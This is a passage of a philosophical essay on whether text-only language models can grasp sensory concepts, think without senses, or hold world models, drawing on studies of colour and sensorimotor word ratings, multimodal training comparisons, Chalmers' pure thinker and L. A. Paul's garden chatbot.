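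A score of 23% is low, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the small drop from the true to the rotated worlds is more informative. If GPT-3 had relied on remembered codes, rotation should have lowered its score sharply. It seems to have combined the examples in the prompt with relations among colours that it had learned from text. Those relations did not tie "red" to any particular place in the colour space, since the model did nearly as well when the examples put the word in the wrong place. This is Newman's problem on a small scale. The result also suggests a partial solution, since a learner that knows the relations may need only a few fixed points to work out many of the others. In this experiment, though, the fixed points were given as numbers, without showing the model any colours.

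Newer models capture colour structure more accurately. Allen mentions language models whose judgments of colour similarity match people's. Xie and Alanwar report that colour vocabularies elicited from language models come close to the best possible balance between having few words and being precise, as those of human languages do. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes several studies in which the internal states of text-only models align with those of models trained on images or other sensory data. Text can therefore convey more about the relations among colours than the weak matches of 2021 showed.

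### Rating thousands of words

Many words besides colour words have something to do with sensing or moving. In the broadest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from two large surveys of English speakers.

For the first survey, the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. Xu and colleagues used seven of these scales, which they called non-sensorimotor. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensing the inside of one's own body). They also rated how much they experience it through actions of the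 feet and legs, the hands and arms, the mouth and throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, had learned only from text, while the other two, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, had also learned from images. The researchers first asked how much the models themselves experienced a word by sensing or moving, but the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question to how much "human beings" experience it.

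GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for the hands and arms. To measure the gap, Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with people on the seven non-sensorimotor features with its agreement on the eleven sensory and motor ones. This gives 77 comparisons for each model. The effect size is the share of comparisons in which agreement was higher on the non-sensorimotor feature, minus the share in which it was lower:

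| Model | Trained on | Higher on the non-sensorimotor feature | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 67 of 77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 65 of 77 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | text | 76 of 77 | 0.97 |
| Gemini | text and images | 77 of 77 | 1.00 |

The published article gives Gemini's effect size as 0.10, but this must be a misprint, because 77 out of 77 makes it 1.00.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person did. In 16 of 28 tests on non-sensorimotor features, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true in 4 of 24 tests on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features, and all six of those results came from GPT-4. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individuals was 2.8 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was 0.05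 below.

Xu and colleagues then applied the colour method to whole groups of features. For example, they represented each word by its six sensory ratings, calculated the distances between words, and compared these distances in models and people. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was slightly lower for sensory than for non-sensorimotor features (by 0.13 standard deviations) and much lower for motor features (by 1.87). For the Google models, it was much lower for both sensory (by 2.46) and motor features (by 2.24), with no significant difference between the two. So the steady fall from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features describes OpenAI's models better than Google's. The researchers suggest that people may write less about how movements are performed, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

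Finally, they looked at what training on images might add. In people's ratings, some features correlate closely with sight, including touch and how easily a word brings an image to mind. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for these features. The strength of a feature's correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% between the Google models.

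### Gaps that have closed

Besides being trained on images, GPT-4 is thought to be about ten times larger than GPT-3.5. Its success with taste is hard to credit to pictures, since people's ratings for taste and sight are almost unrelated. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4, and they cite this as support for their conclusion that sensory and motor features remain difficult. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so its result suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

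Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tested the effect of other kinds of input more directly. Using 3,611 of the Lancaster words, they compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which they judged similar in size but which also handles sound and video. As a benchmark, they repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' ratings.

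| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

GPT-4's agreement with people on taste, smell and sight did not differ significantly from people's agreement with one another. GPT-4o did no better overall despite its extra kinds of input, and did much worse on sight. The models still tended to give higher ratings than people did, and to spread them over more senses.

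Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave the same two surveys to eight models, most of them small. They too found lower agreement on the senses than on features like pleasantness, but their models trained on images did no better on sight than the others. Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, also reports that models do poorly on the Lancaster ratings.

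In 2023, a leading text-only model could not rate how much people experience things by touch, but it is no longer true that language models in general do badly on such ratings. The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so their remaining shortfalls are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A related claim became outdated even sooner. In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) used the Mary thought experiment as the basis for a test of how written words look and sound. Most text-only models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o did far better, and Lee and Lim could not explain why.

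### A rating is a description

A model that does badly at rating how strongly people experience things through each sense either lacks a description or fails to use one it has. Anyone can write down that people experience lemons strongly by tasting, or that people give lemons 4.45 out of 5 for taste. A low score therefore doesn't show what a thinker loses by never having tasted or touched anything.

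Conde and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, rated the word "lemon" 0.01 for taste, while GPT-4o rated it 4.49. Gemma's training data probably included text saying that lemons taste sour. But Conde and colleagues kept the survey's original wording, which asks how much *you* experience something by tasting it, and Gemma's answer to that question, taken literally, was better than GPT-4o's.

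The best evidence that descriptions were missing comes from *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers briefly fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words for eleven sensory and motor features, then tested it on 1,572 other words. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between word similarities in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. The model's ratings for sight were at first slightly negatively correlated with people's. After fine-tuning, its ratings for seven of the eleven features correlated with people's at above 0.8. Taste reached only 0.56, perhaps because most words score close to zero for taste and so gave the model little to learn from.

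Wu and colleagues say that this kind of training can steer a model towards "more embodied, grounded patterns". But the training used only numbers that people had written down. To rate words that were not in the training set, the model must have drawn on what it had already learned about them, and GPT-4o-mini had learned from images as well as text. The ratings seem to have taught it how to turn that knowledge into answers on this scale. Training that presented sensory judgments in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which also suggests that part of the original gap came from the task.

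A model's behaviour can also hide what it has learned. Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, had 18 models write stories from 1,000 prompts and added existing stories by GPT-3.5 and by people. All 19 models differed from people on at least ten of twelve measures of sensory language. Gemini models used more of it than people did, while most of the others used less. Yet the researchers could usually tell from the internal states of five models how strongly a story appealed to at least some of the senses. They also found that, among answers people had compared to train an AI assistant, the rejected ones contained more visual language. A model that uses little sensory language may therefore do so because of what people rewarded during training, not because it failed to learn about the senses from text.

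### What the codebook leaves out

Xie and Alanwar argue that text gives a model the relations among the codebook's entries but not their content. They illustrate this with a parlour game in which one person describes a picture and another, who cannot see it, draws it. The drawing never matches the picture, but it is close enough for a third person to guess what the picture shows.

The colour experiments support the first half of this account. Models recover relations among colours from text, and GPT-3 could use them to name colours it had no examples of. The ratings are less useful for testing the second half, because "lemons go with taste" is itself a relation between two entries. On Xie and Alanwar's account, models should be able to learn it from text. An early model that got such ratings wrong had failed to recover something that text does contain, and Wu and colleagues largely closed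 the gap by supplying more of the same kind of information.

"Content" is also ambiguous. It could mean fine detail, such as the exact shade of crimson. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that language models recover the boundaries of people's categories but lose fine distinctions within them. But text can specify fine detail too. An RGB code specifies a shade more exactly than most people could remember it, and someone who has never seen crimson can type the code into a computer to display it. So text can contain instructions for producing a colour, as well as its name and its neighbours. Those instructions still only produce light on a screen, and someone has to look at it to see how the colour looks. If content means how crimson looks, Xie and Alanwar may well be right that text does not contain it, but none of these experiments tests that.

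Xie and Alanwar support the idea of private content with Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of the beetle. Everyone has a box that only they can look into, and everyone calls what is in it a "beetle". The word works in conversation whether or not the boxes contain the same thing. They say researchers have now measured this, finding between 5 and 13 meanings for ordinary nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. But the researchers can only have found these differences through people's responses, so they are differences in what people can express, whereas nobody else could ever check what is in a person's box.

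The story also weakens the case against language models. If people can talk successfully about beetles when their boxes hold different things, then the word's public use doesn't depend on having a particular thing in the box. A model with an empty box might still use the word properly, though it would lack whatever the others see when they look inside.

### Could any test detect acquaintance?

The results for taste suggest that ratings depend only loosely on experience. Presumably everyone in the Lancaster survey had tasted food, yet two groups of them agreed on taste at only 0.47. GPT-4, which has never tasted anything, agreed with them equally well. This score measures how well a person or model predicts other people's ratings.

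Tests other than ratings have the same problem. As Trott pointed out, a model could in principle have learned any answer that people can put into words from text, so passing a test can't prove acquaintance. Failing can't disprove it either, because a person who sees red normally may not know the name of the shade.

A better test would require an answer that the model could not have found in any text. Daniel Dennett's version of Mary immediately recognises that the banana she is shown is blue. Suppose engineers connected a text-only model to a camera, gave it no labelled pictures, and showed it a blue banana among many other things. The camera's signals would have their own pattern of similarities. Because human colour space is uneven, the model might match that pattern with the one it had learned from words, just as Kawakita and colleagues matched different people's colours without using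 names. If it then called the banana blue, text would have given it enough to recognise a colour the first time it received one. That would strongly support the second-hand argument, since David Lewis saw no reason to expect lessons to produce such an ability. It would still not show that the model was acquainted with blue, because a program that only matched two tables of distances could give the same answer.

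Researchers can also look inside the model. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose checking whether a system's answers are right, and also whether the mechanisms that produce them belong to the system, whether it acquired those mechanisms through its own learning, and whether it does worse with them switched off. Applied to colour, such an audit could show that a model uses the structure that Abdou and colleagues detected. But it compares the system with a standard chosen by the auditor, such as CIELAB or the Lancaster ratings, and Quigley and Maynard accept that agreement with the standard does not establish that the standard captures the system's own content. The audit also does not measure the awareness that acquaintance requires.

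When a friend says that a sunset is red, we believe that she sees red partly because we know that she has eyes and a brain much like ours, and that light from the sunset is reaching her eyes. A text-only model has no eyes, and no light from a sunset has ever reached it. This is a much better reason to doubt that it is acquainted with red than any score on a colour test, and that reason would remain even if the model scored perfectly.

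## A thinker without senses and a chatbot that has never seen the garden

A text-only model has no eyes, which is a good reason to doubt that it is acquainted with red. Some critics go further and conclude that such a model cannot think at all. As Chalmers sets it out, their argument has two premises: language models lack sensory capacities, and genuine thought requires them.

The second premise has a long history. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, and David Hume traced all simple ideas to sensory impressions. Chalmers calls the premise the sense-thought thesis, which says that anything that thinks must at some time have been able to sense. He counts a capacity as sensory if it takes input from outside, involves sensory experience, or represents things in an analog way, roughly as a picture does. Feeling the position of one's own limbs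 also counts. He argues that a being could think without ever having been able to sense in any of these ways, and he calls such a being a pure thinker.

### The floating man

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching one another. Avicenna had no doubt that the man would affirm his own existence, but not that he had limbs or that anything outside him existed. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Chalmers takes the story as an imperfect case of thinking without sensing, since the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes and may feel how his body is arranged.

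Real people don't provide a better case of a thinker without senses. Even Helen Keller could touch, taste and smell. Chalmers knows of nobody born without any working sense, and he thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. But this may be true only of human development. Aristotle and Aquinas, who believed that humans need senses to think, made an exception for angels and God.

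Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs. It begins by judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof needs little equipment: multiply all the primes on any finite list, add 1, and no prime that divides the result can be on the list. Nothing in these steps seems to depend on having seen or touched anything. Chalmers holds that if we can conceive of such a system, it is possible unless something defeats the inference. He considers several possible defeaters:

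- Thinking might have a hidden essence. Scientists could discover that all human thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses. A being without that state would then only be doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would be on a par with thinking.
- All concepts might consist partly of sensory material, as Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz have argued for humans. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and notes that even Barsalou allows AI systems to have concepts of another kind.
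- All thought might depend on links to the thinker's surroundings. Putnam and Burge gave good reasons to believe this of some thoughts, but not of "two plus two is four".
- All thought might depend on tools, on the body or on movement. Here too, Chalmers thinks that the evidence supports only a claim about some thoughts.

These replies have some force, but being able to conceive of something is weak evidence that it is possible. People could once conceive of water that was not H₂O. We also imagine the system's thoughts using minds that have always had senses, so we may be attributing more to it than we realize. Chalmers accepts that his arguments are "far from conclusive" and that a hidden essence could still be found.

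### What a pure thinker could think

If pure thinkers are possible, Chalmers expects them to do much more than arithmetic. They could think "I think, therefore I am" and use general concepts such as object, property, cause, law and truth. A pure thinker that could observe its own thoughts might develop a small science of what causes them. It could also speculate about the outside world, for instance that three quantities are related by a certain law.

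Newman's theorem is a problem for this last kind of thought, because a thinker that supposes only that some quantities stand in *some* relations with a certain pattern supposes almost nothing. Chalmers can answer that his pure thinker also has the concepts of law and cause, so it can suppose that the relations are lawful or causal. Newman himself suggested a similar solution. This answer depends largely on whether a being with no body could know what causing is. Perhaps it could learn this from the way one of its thoughts leads to another.

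The thinker could not fully grasp other concepts. Chalmers lists "red", "painful" and "loud", and also "walking", "dancing" and "singing". It could understand space as mathematics describes it, but not as people see it and move through it. It could not think "this" about an object in front of it. It could think about water or Barack Obama only through a description, such as "the person with such-and-such characteristics".

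The philosopher Catherine Wilson, writing about the immortal souls that Descartes believed in, says that without bodies we would be "numb and inert". Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he denies that its thinking would amount to almost nothing.

### Adding language

A text-only model receives and produces text, so Chalmers compares it to what he calls a pure thinker/talker. This is a pure thinker that can also understand and use language, but receives words digitally rather than through hearing or sight.

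Language gives a chatbot much that a pure thinker lacks. After reading that Obama is from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it can think about Obama himself, because the name's history leads back to him. It can learn theorems, scientific laws and much history from testimony. If someone looking at a stranger writes "that person is hungry", it can reply about "that person" and mean the stranger. With "red", however, it is no better off than Mary in her room. It can use the word knowledgeably, but only by deferring to people who can see.

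This result is fairly favorable to the second-hand argument. It implies that words can pass on reference, structure and many truths, and that they fall short only of giving a full grasp of concepts tied to sensing and moving. But Chalmers begins with a being that can already think and understand language. He argues only that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from doing either, not that they can do so. A defender of the second-hand argument still has to show that training on text produces a thinker.

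### The chatbot and the garden

L. A. Paul discussed a more everyday case in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026: a chatbot that describes Koraku-en, a landscape garden in Japan, without ever having seen it. She says such a system can have "instrumental knowledge", which she and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim had defined by a set of abilities in a 2023 paper. They contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge of people, who rely on structured internal models of the world. On this definition, a chatbot that can answer visitors' questions and summarise a guidebook has instrumental knowledge of the garden. It has worldly knowledge only to the extent that these abilities rest on a world model, and Paul takes it as a premise that such systems lack world models.

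Some definitions of knowledge make world models less important. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from philosophy to language models. One, from Crispin Sartwell, requires a true belief that fits with the believer's other beliefs. Under this definition, a chatbot that places Koraku-en in Japan would also have to say that a visitor from Paris must leave Europe to get there. Another, from J. L. Austin, requires a belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters, which is close to instrumental knowledge. The other three are based on justification, intellectual virtue, or the idea that knowledge is basic and has no further definition. None of the five refers to the senses. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two professions preferred different definitions, so some disputes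 about what chatbots know may be about the meaning of "know".

The philosophers Piccinini and Hetherington require more, holding that knowing a fact involves knowing how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, and use it to guide action when needed. A chatbot might use what it has learned about Koraku-en to give a visitor correct directions. It is harder to say whether its representation is grounded in the garden, because the chatbot is connected to the garden only through what people wrote.

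Paul's premise about world models can be tested. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, build on her work with Yildirim to define a world model, minimally, as a representation of a system's surroundings that preserves their structure and affects what the system does. Suppose one guidebook says that a teahouse stands due west of a pond, and another says that a hill rises the same distance due north of the teahouse. A chatbot with a world model should have internal states that match this layout, and should use them to answer that the hill is north-west of the pond, even if nobody has written that down. If researchers altered those states to change the hill's represented position, the answer should change to match.

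Millière and Buckner describe an experiment of this kind with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without any picture of the board. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. So a system can learn something like a map of a board from a record of moves alone.

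Later studies suggest that Othello-GPT's map is less tidy than it looked, because the model relies on many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict. There is no evidence that it plays out future moves. A model may also form a map without using it. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, cite a study by Michael Lepori and colleagues in which language models read a random walk through a hidden layout. The models came to encode the layout but largely failed to use it.

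Paul's premise is therefore too strong if it means that a model can't learn even a minimal world model by predicting sequences. It is easier to defend if a world model has to be consistent throughout and usable for planning. A garden is also harder to recover than an Othello board, because the moves of a game determine where every piece stands, while even a shelf of guidebooks would leave the position of some stones open. Millière and Buckner call it controversial whether ordinary language models exploit this kind of match between sequences and real-world structures.

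### Whether sensing improves reasoning

Photographs would help the chatbot answer questions about how the garden looks, but it is less obvious that they would help it reason about anything else. Picturing a problem can help people with mathematics, and visual memory can help them remember things. Chalmers looked for a similar benefit in language models. His main evidence was GPT-4, which OpenAI tested in 2023 with and without its ability to handle images. The two versions usually had equal or very similar scores on exams such as those for law school.

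Chalmers also had a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose engineers converted all of one model's image data into text and gave it to a text-only model of similar size and design. Both models would have the same information. Chalmers thinks a powerful model could easily translate between the two formats, so the image-trained model should do no better on questions posed in words. He compares this with Mary's case. If she reasons perfectly, it is not clear that seeing red would let her answer any question she could not already answer in her room. If she has ordinary human limits, seeing red might make some questions easier.

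Developers have since run more careful comparisons. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), by Jin Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba, compares a text-only model with one of the same size that also learned from images, sound and video. Both had the same text data. On 13 tests posed in text, the model with extra senses scored higher on seven, lower on five and the same on one. These are some of the scores, including its largest gain and its largest loss:

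| Test | Text only | Text, images, sound and video |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.24 | 81.69 |
| Hard graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 38.24 | 40.14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.83 | 91.36 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.84 | 60.42 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 69.70 | 73.96 |
| Programming in several languages (MultiPL-E) | 65.75 | 64.79 |

The average gain over all 13 tests is about 0.7 points, and Xu and colleagues report no measurable benefit to language ability from adding images or sound. They found that text, however, substantially improves performance on vision and sound. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training on text-only reasoning problems also improved a model's reasoning about sounds and images, more than a full course of audio-visual training did, although it made the model's perception worse.

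Learning to process images can even make a language model worse at answering written questions. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA, a model built by adding vision to the language model Vicuna, consistently did worse than Vicuna on the same questions.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, found a clear case of the opposite. They gave models long lists of statements such as "Orange is liked by John" and "John lives in Mumbai", then asked where the person who likes oranges lives. The text-only model Qwen3-8B answered 62.6% of these retrieval questions correctly, while the version with vision answered 76.0%.

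To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model of their own on written lists of up to eight coloured shapes. On longer lists, it was right only 37.2% of the time. They then trained it on pictures of coloured shapes, and later on a mixture of pictures and text. Its score on the longer written lists rose to 69.5%. The text-trained model had been finding each answer by its position in the list. Pictures have no fixed order, so this shortcut stopped working, and the model learned to match colours to shapes by content. It kept this method when text was added back to its training.

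This is a real benefit of training on images, but it has little to do with how colours look. When the researchers scattered meaningless filler through the written lists to make positions less reliable, the text-only model reached 57.5%, achieving nearly two-thirds of the improvement without pictures. A related result has even less to do with seeing the world. In *See the Text* (2025), a model improved more on ordinary text tests after training on images of written instructions than after training on the instructions as text.

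Singh and colleagues tested something closer to visual imagination. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and asked models to count each kind of shape. The models received either the finished picture or only the program, with its lines in random order. The program contains all the information needed to count the shapes. For example, if one side of a shape runs from (0, 0) to (4, 2) and the next from (4, 2) to (3, 4), the sides point along (4, 2) and (−1, 2). Since 4 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 0, they meet at a right angle.

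Models with vision did far better with the picture than with the program. Given only the program, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from. So these models from 2024 and 2025 did not translate between formats nearly as easily as Chalmers expected powerful models to. Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of one model to form, from the program alone, the internal state that the original had formed from the picture. The copy became better at counting shapes from programs, even for drawings with up to eight shapes, although its training had used drawings with no more than four and included no mention of counting.

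A way of processing pictures can thus improve reasoning about text, though ordinary training on images did not produce this improvement. It came from a useful arrangement of information that the program already contained. The result does not require the model to have seen anything in the way Mary sees a tomato.

### Whether a described pain can lead to action

A cook who reads that hot oil causes terrible burns will probably turn the pan's handle away from the edge of the stove, because she already dislikes being hurt. A reader who did not mind pain, whether their own or other people's, would learn the same fact but might leave the handle where it was. So a description of pain can motivate a person, but only if they are already averse to pain.

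A language model needs a substitute for that aversion. Millière and Buckner discuss Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps. They think many systems built on language models arguably qualify. If engineers gave such a system the goal of preventing burns in a kitchen, a written account of what hot oil does could be enough for it to act well. For a system to have desires, Butlin also requires it to use its goals in practical reasoning and to acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most current systems get their goals from designers. The kitchen system would therefore act on the description because people dislike burns, whether or not it dislikes anything itself.

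For many purposes this is enough. Paul Brand's experience with his patients suggests that felt pain is harder to ignore than a description, but a robot could have a reflex it cannot override and still feel nothing.

The robot may well have no reason of its own to avoid injury, because nothing would be bad *for it*. That matters a great deal to whether anyone could wrong the robot by damaging it, but much less to whether the robot keeps a cook's hands out of the oil.

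### Three accounts of what words mean

On a truth-conditional account, the meaning of a sentence is the way the world must be for the sentence to be true. "The pan is hot" is true if a certain pan has a high temperature, so its words must connect to pans and heat. Many critics of language models assume something like this account and doubt that text provides the connection.

Conceptual-role accounts hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a wider system of thought, especially in inferences. Someone who understands "hot" will infer that a hot pan can burn a hand and that it was recently on a stove. According to Millière and Buckner, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models' performance suggests the models are learning such roles. They pointed out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they have no clear referents in the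 world. People use concepts when they write, so text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts are related.

No perpetual motion machine exists, but machines and moving things do. The phrase can have a meaning without a referent because its parts already have meanings, as with Harnad's peekaboo unicorn. The example doesn't show that every word in a language could get its meaning in this way.

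Ned Block, who developed a conceptual-role account in the 1980s, himself wondered whether a role *is* a word's content or only helps to determine it. Another difficulty is that if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, learning one new fact about stoves might change the meaning of every word. The roles Block had in mind also run from sensory inputs to behaviour. A text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense, so it could have at most the middle part of such a role.

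Chalmers combines the two approaches. He thinks a pure thinker's concepts get their content from their roles in inference, but that this content is fully truth-conditional, so the thinker's thoughts can be true or false of the world. This is most convincing for words like "and" and "two". Inferences alone don't settle what "hot" is about, as Newman's theorem would suggest, and Chalmers relies on the linguistic community to connect the word to heat.

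The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy disagree with both. In a 2023 article that Chalmers quotes, they write that word meaning, in people and in AI systems, "must be grounded in perception and action". How much this excludes depends on how direct the grounding has to be. If understanding "red" required having seen something red, people born blind would not understand a word they use sensibly and reason about well. If only *some* of a speaker's words have to be tied to what the speaker has sensed or done, blind people understand "red" and a text-only model doesn't. This weaker requirement is much more plausible, but it still conflicts with the case of the pure thinker, who understands "two" without ever having sensed anything.

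The three accounts therefore differ on whether a text-only model's sentence "the pan is hot" is meaningful. On a truth-conditional account, it is meaningful if the words refer to pans and heat, which they may do through the people who wrote the training text. On a conceptual-role account, it depends on whether the model draws the right inferences, and current models draw many of them. Under Lake and Murphy's requirement, the sentence is not meaningful however well the model uses it, so this requirement is the hardest of the three to test by talking to a model.

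### The image-file puzzle

Chalmers ends with a problem he leaves unsolved. A computer can store a photograph as an RGB code of three numbers for each dot of colour, so a small picture of 100 by 100 dots consists of 30,000 numbers. Engineers can give these numbers to a multimodal model as an image, or write them out as digits and give them to a text-only model. Both models ultimately process sequences of binary numbers in similar ways. If either could have sensory experiences, it is natural to suppose that only the multimodal model would. But it is hard to see why the format of a file should make such a large difference.

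The same puzzle does not arise for people, because the brain handles pictures and words very differently, and someone who hears the 30,000 numbers that encode a photograph read aloud does not see the photograph.

Chalmers considers three possible answers: neither kind of model can have sensory experiences or concepts; both can, if the text-only model receives a suitable written version of the image; or only the multimodal model can, because images and text play different roles inside it. He leans tentatively towards the second, because text-only models process written versions of images so well that this might count as a sort of sensing.

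The experiment with rectangles and trapeziums weakens that ground. It used coordinates instead of a list of dots, but the models handled the written version of a drawing much less well than the drawing itself. At least in those models, images and text played different roles, which fits the view that only the multimodal model could have sensory states. But further training reduced this difference by making the written version produce internal states more like those the picture produced. If a model's experiences depended only on such states, enough training of this kind could remove any difference between reading the program and seeing the drawing. Nobody knows whether they do, or whether the models have any experiences.

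Even if Chalmers is right that a text-only model could sense by reading a written version of an image, this would lend little support to the second-hand argument. The 30,000 numbers record the light that reached a camera, and nobody had to see the garden or feel anything about it to write them down. A model that sensed Koraku-en this way would get its experience from the camera's record, and visitors' writing would still pass on only what they could put into words.
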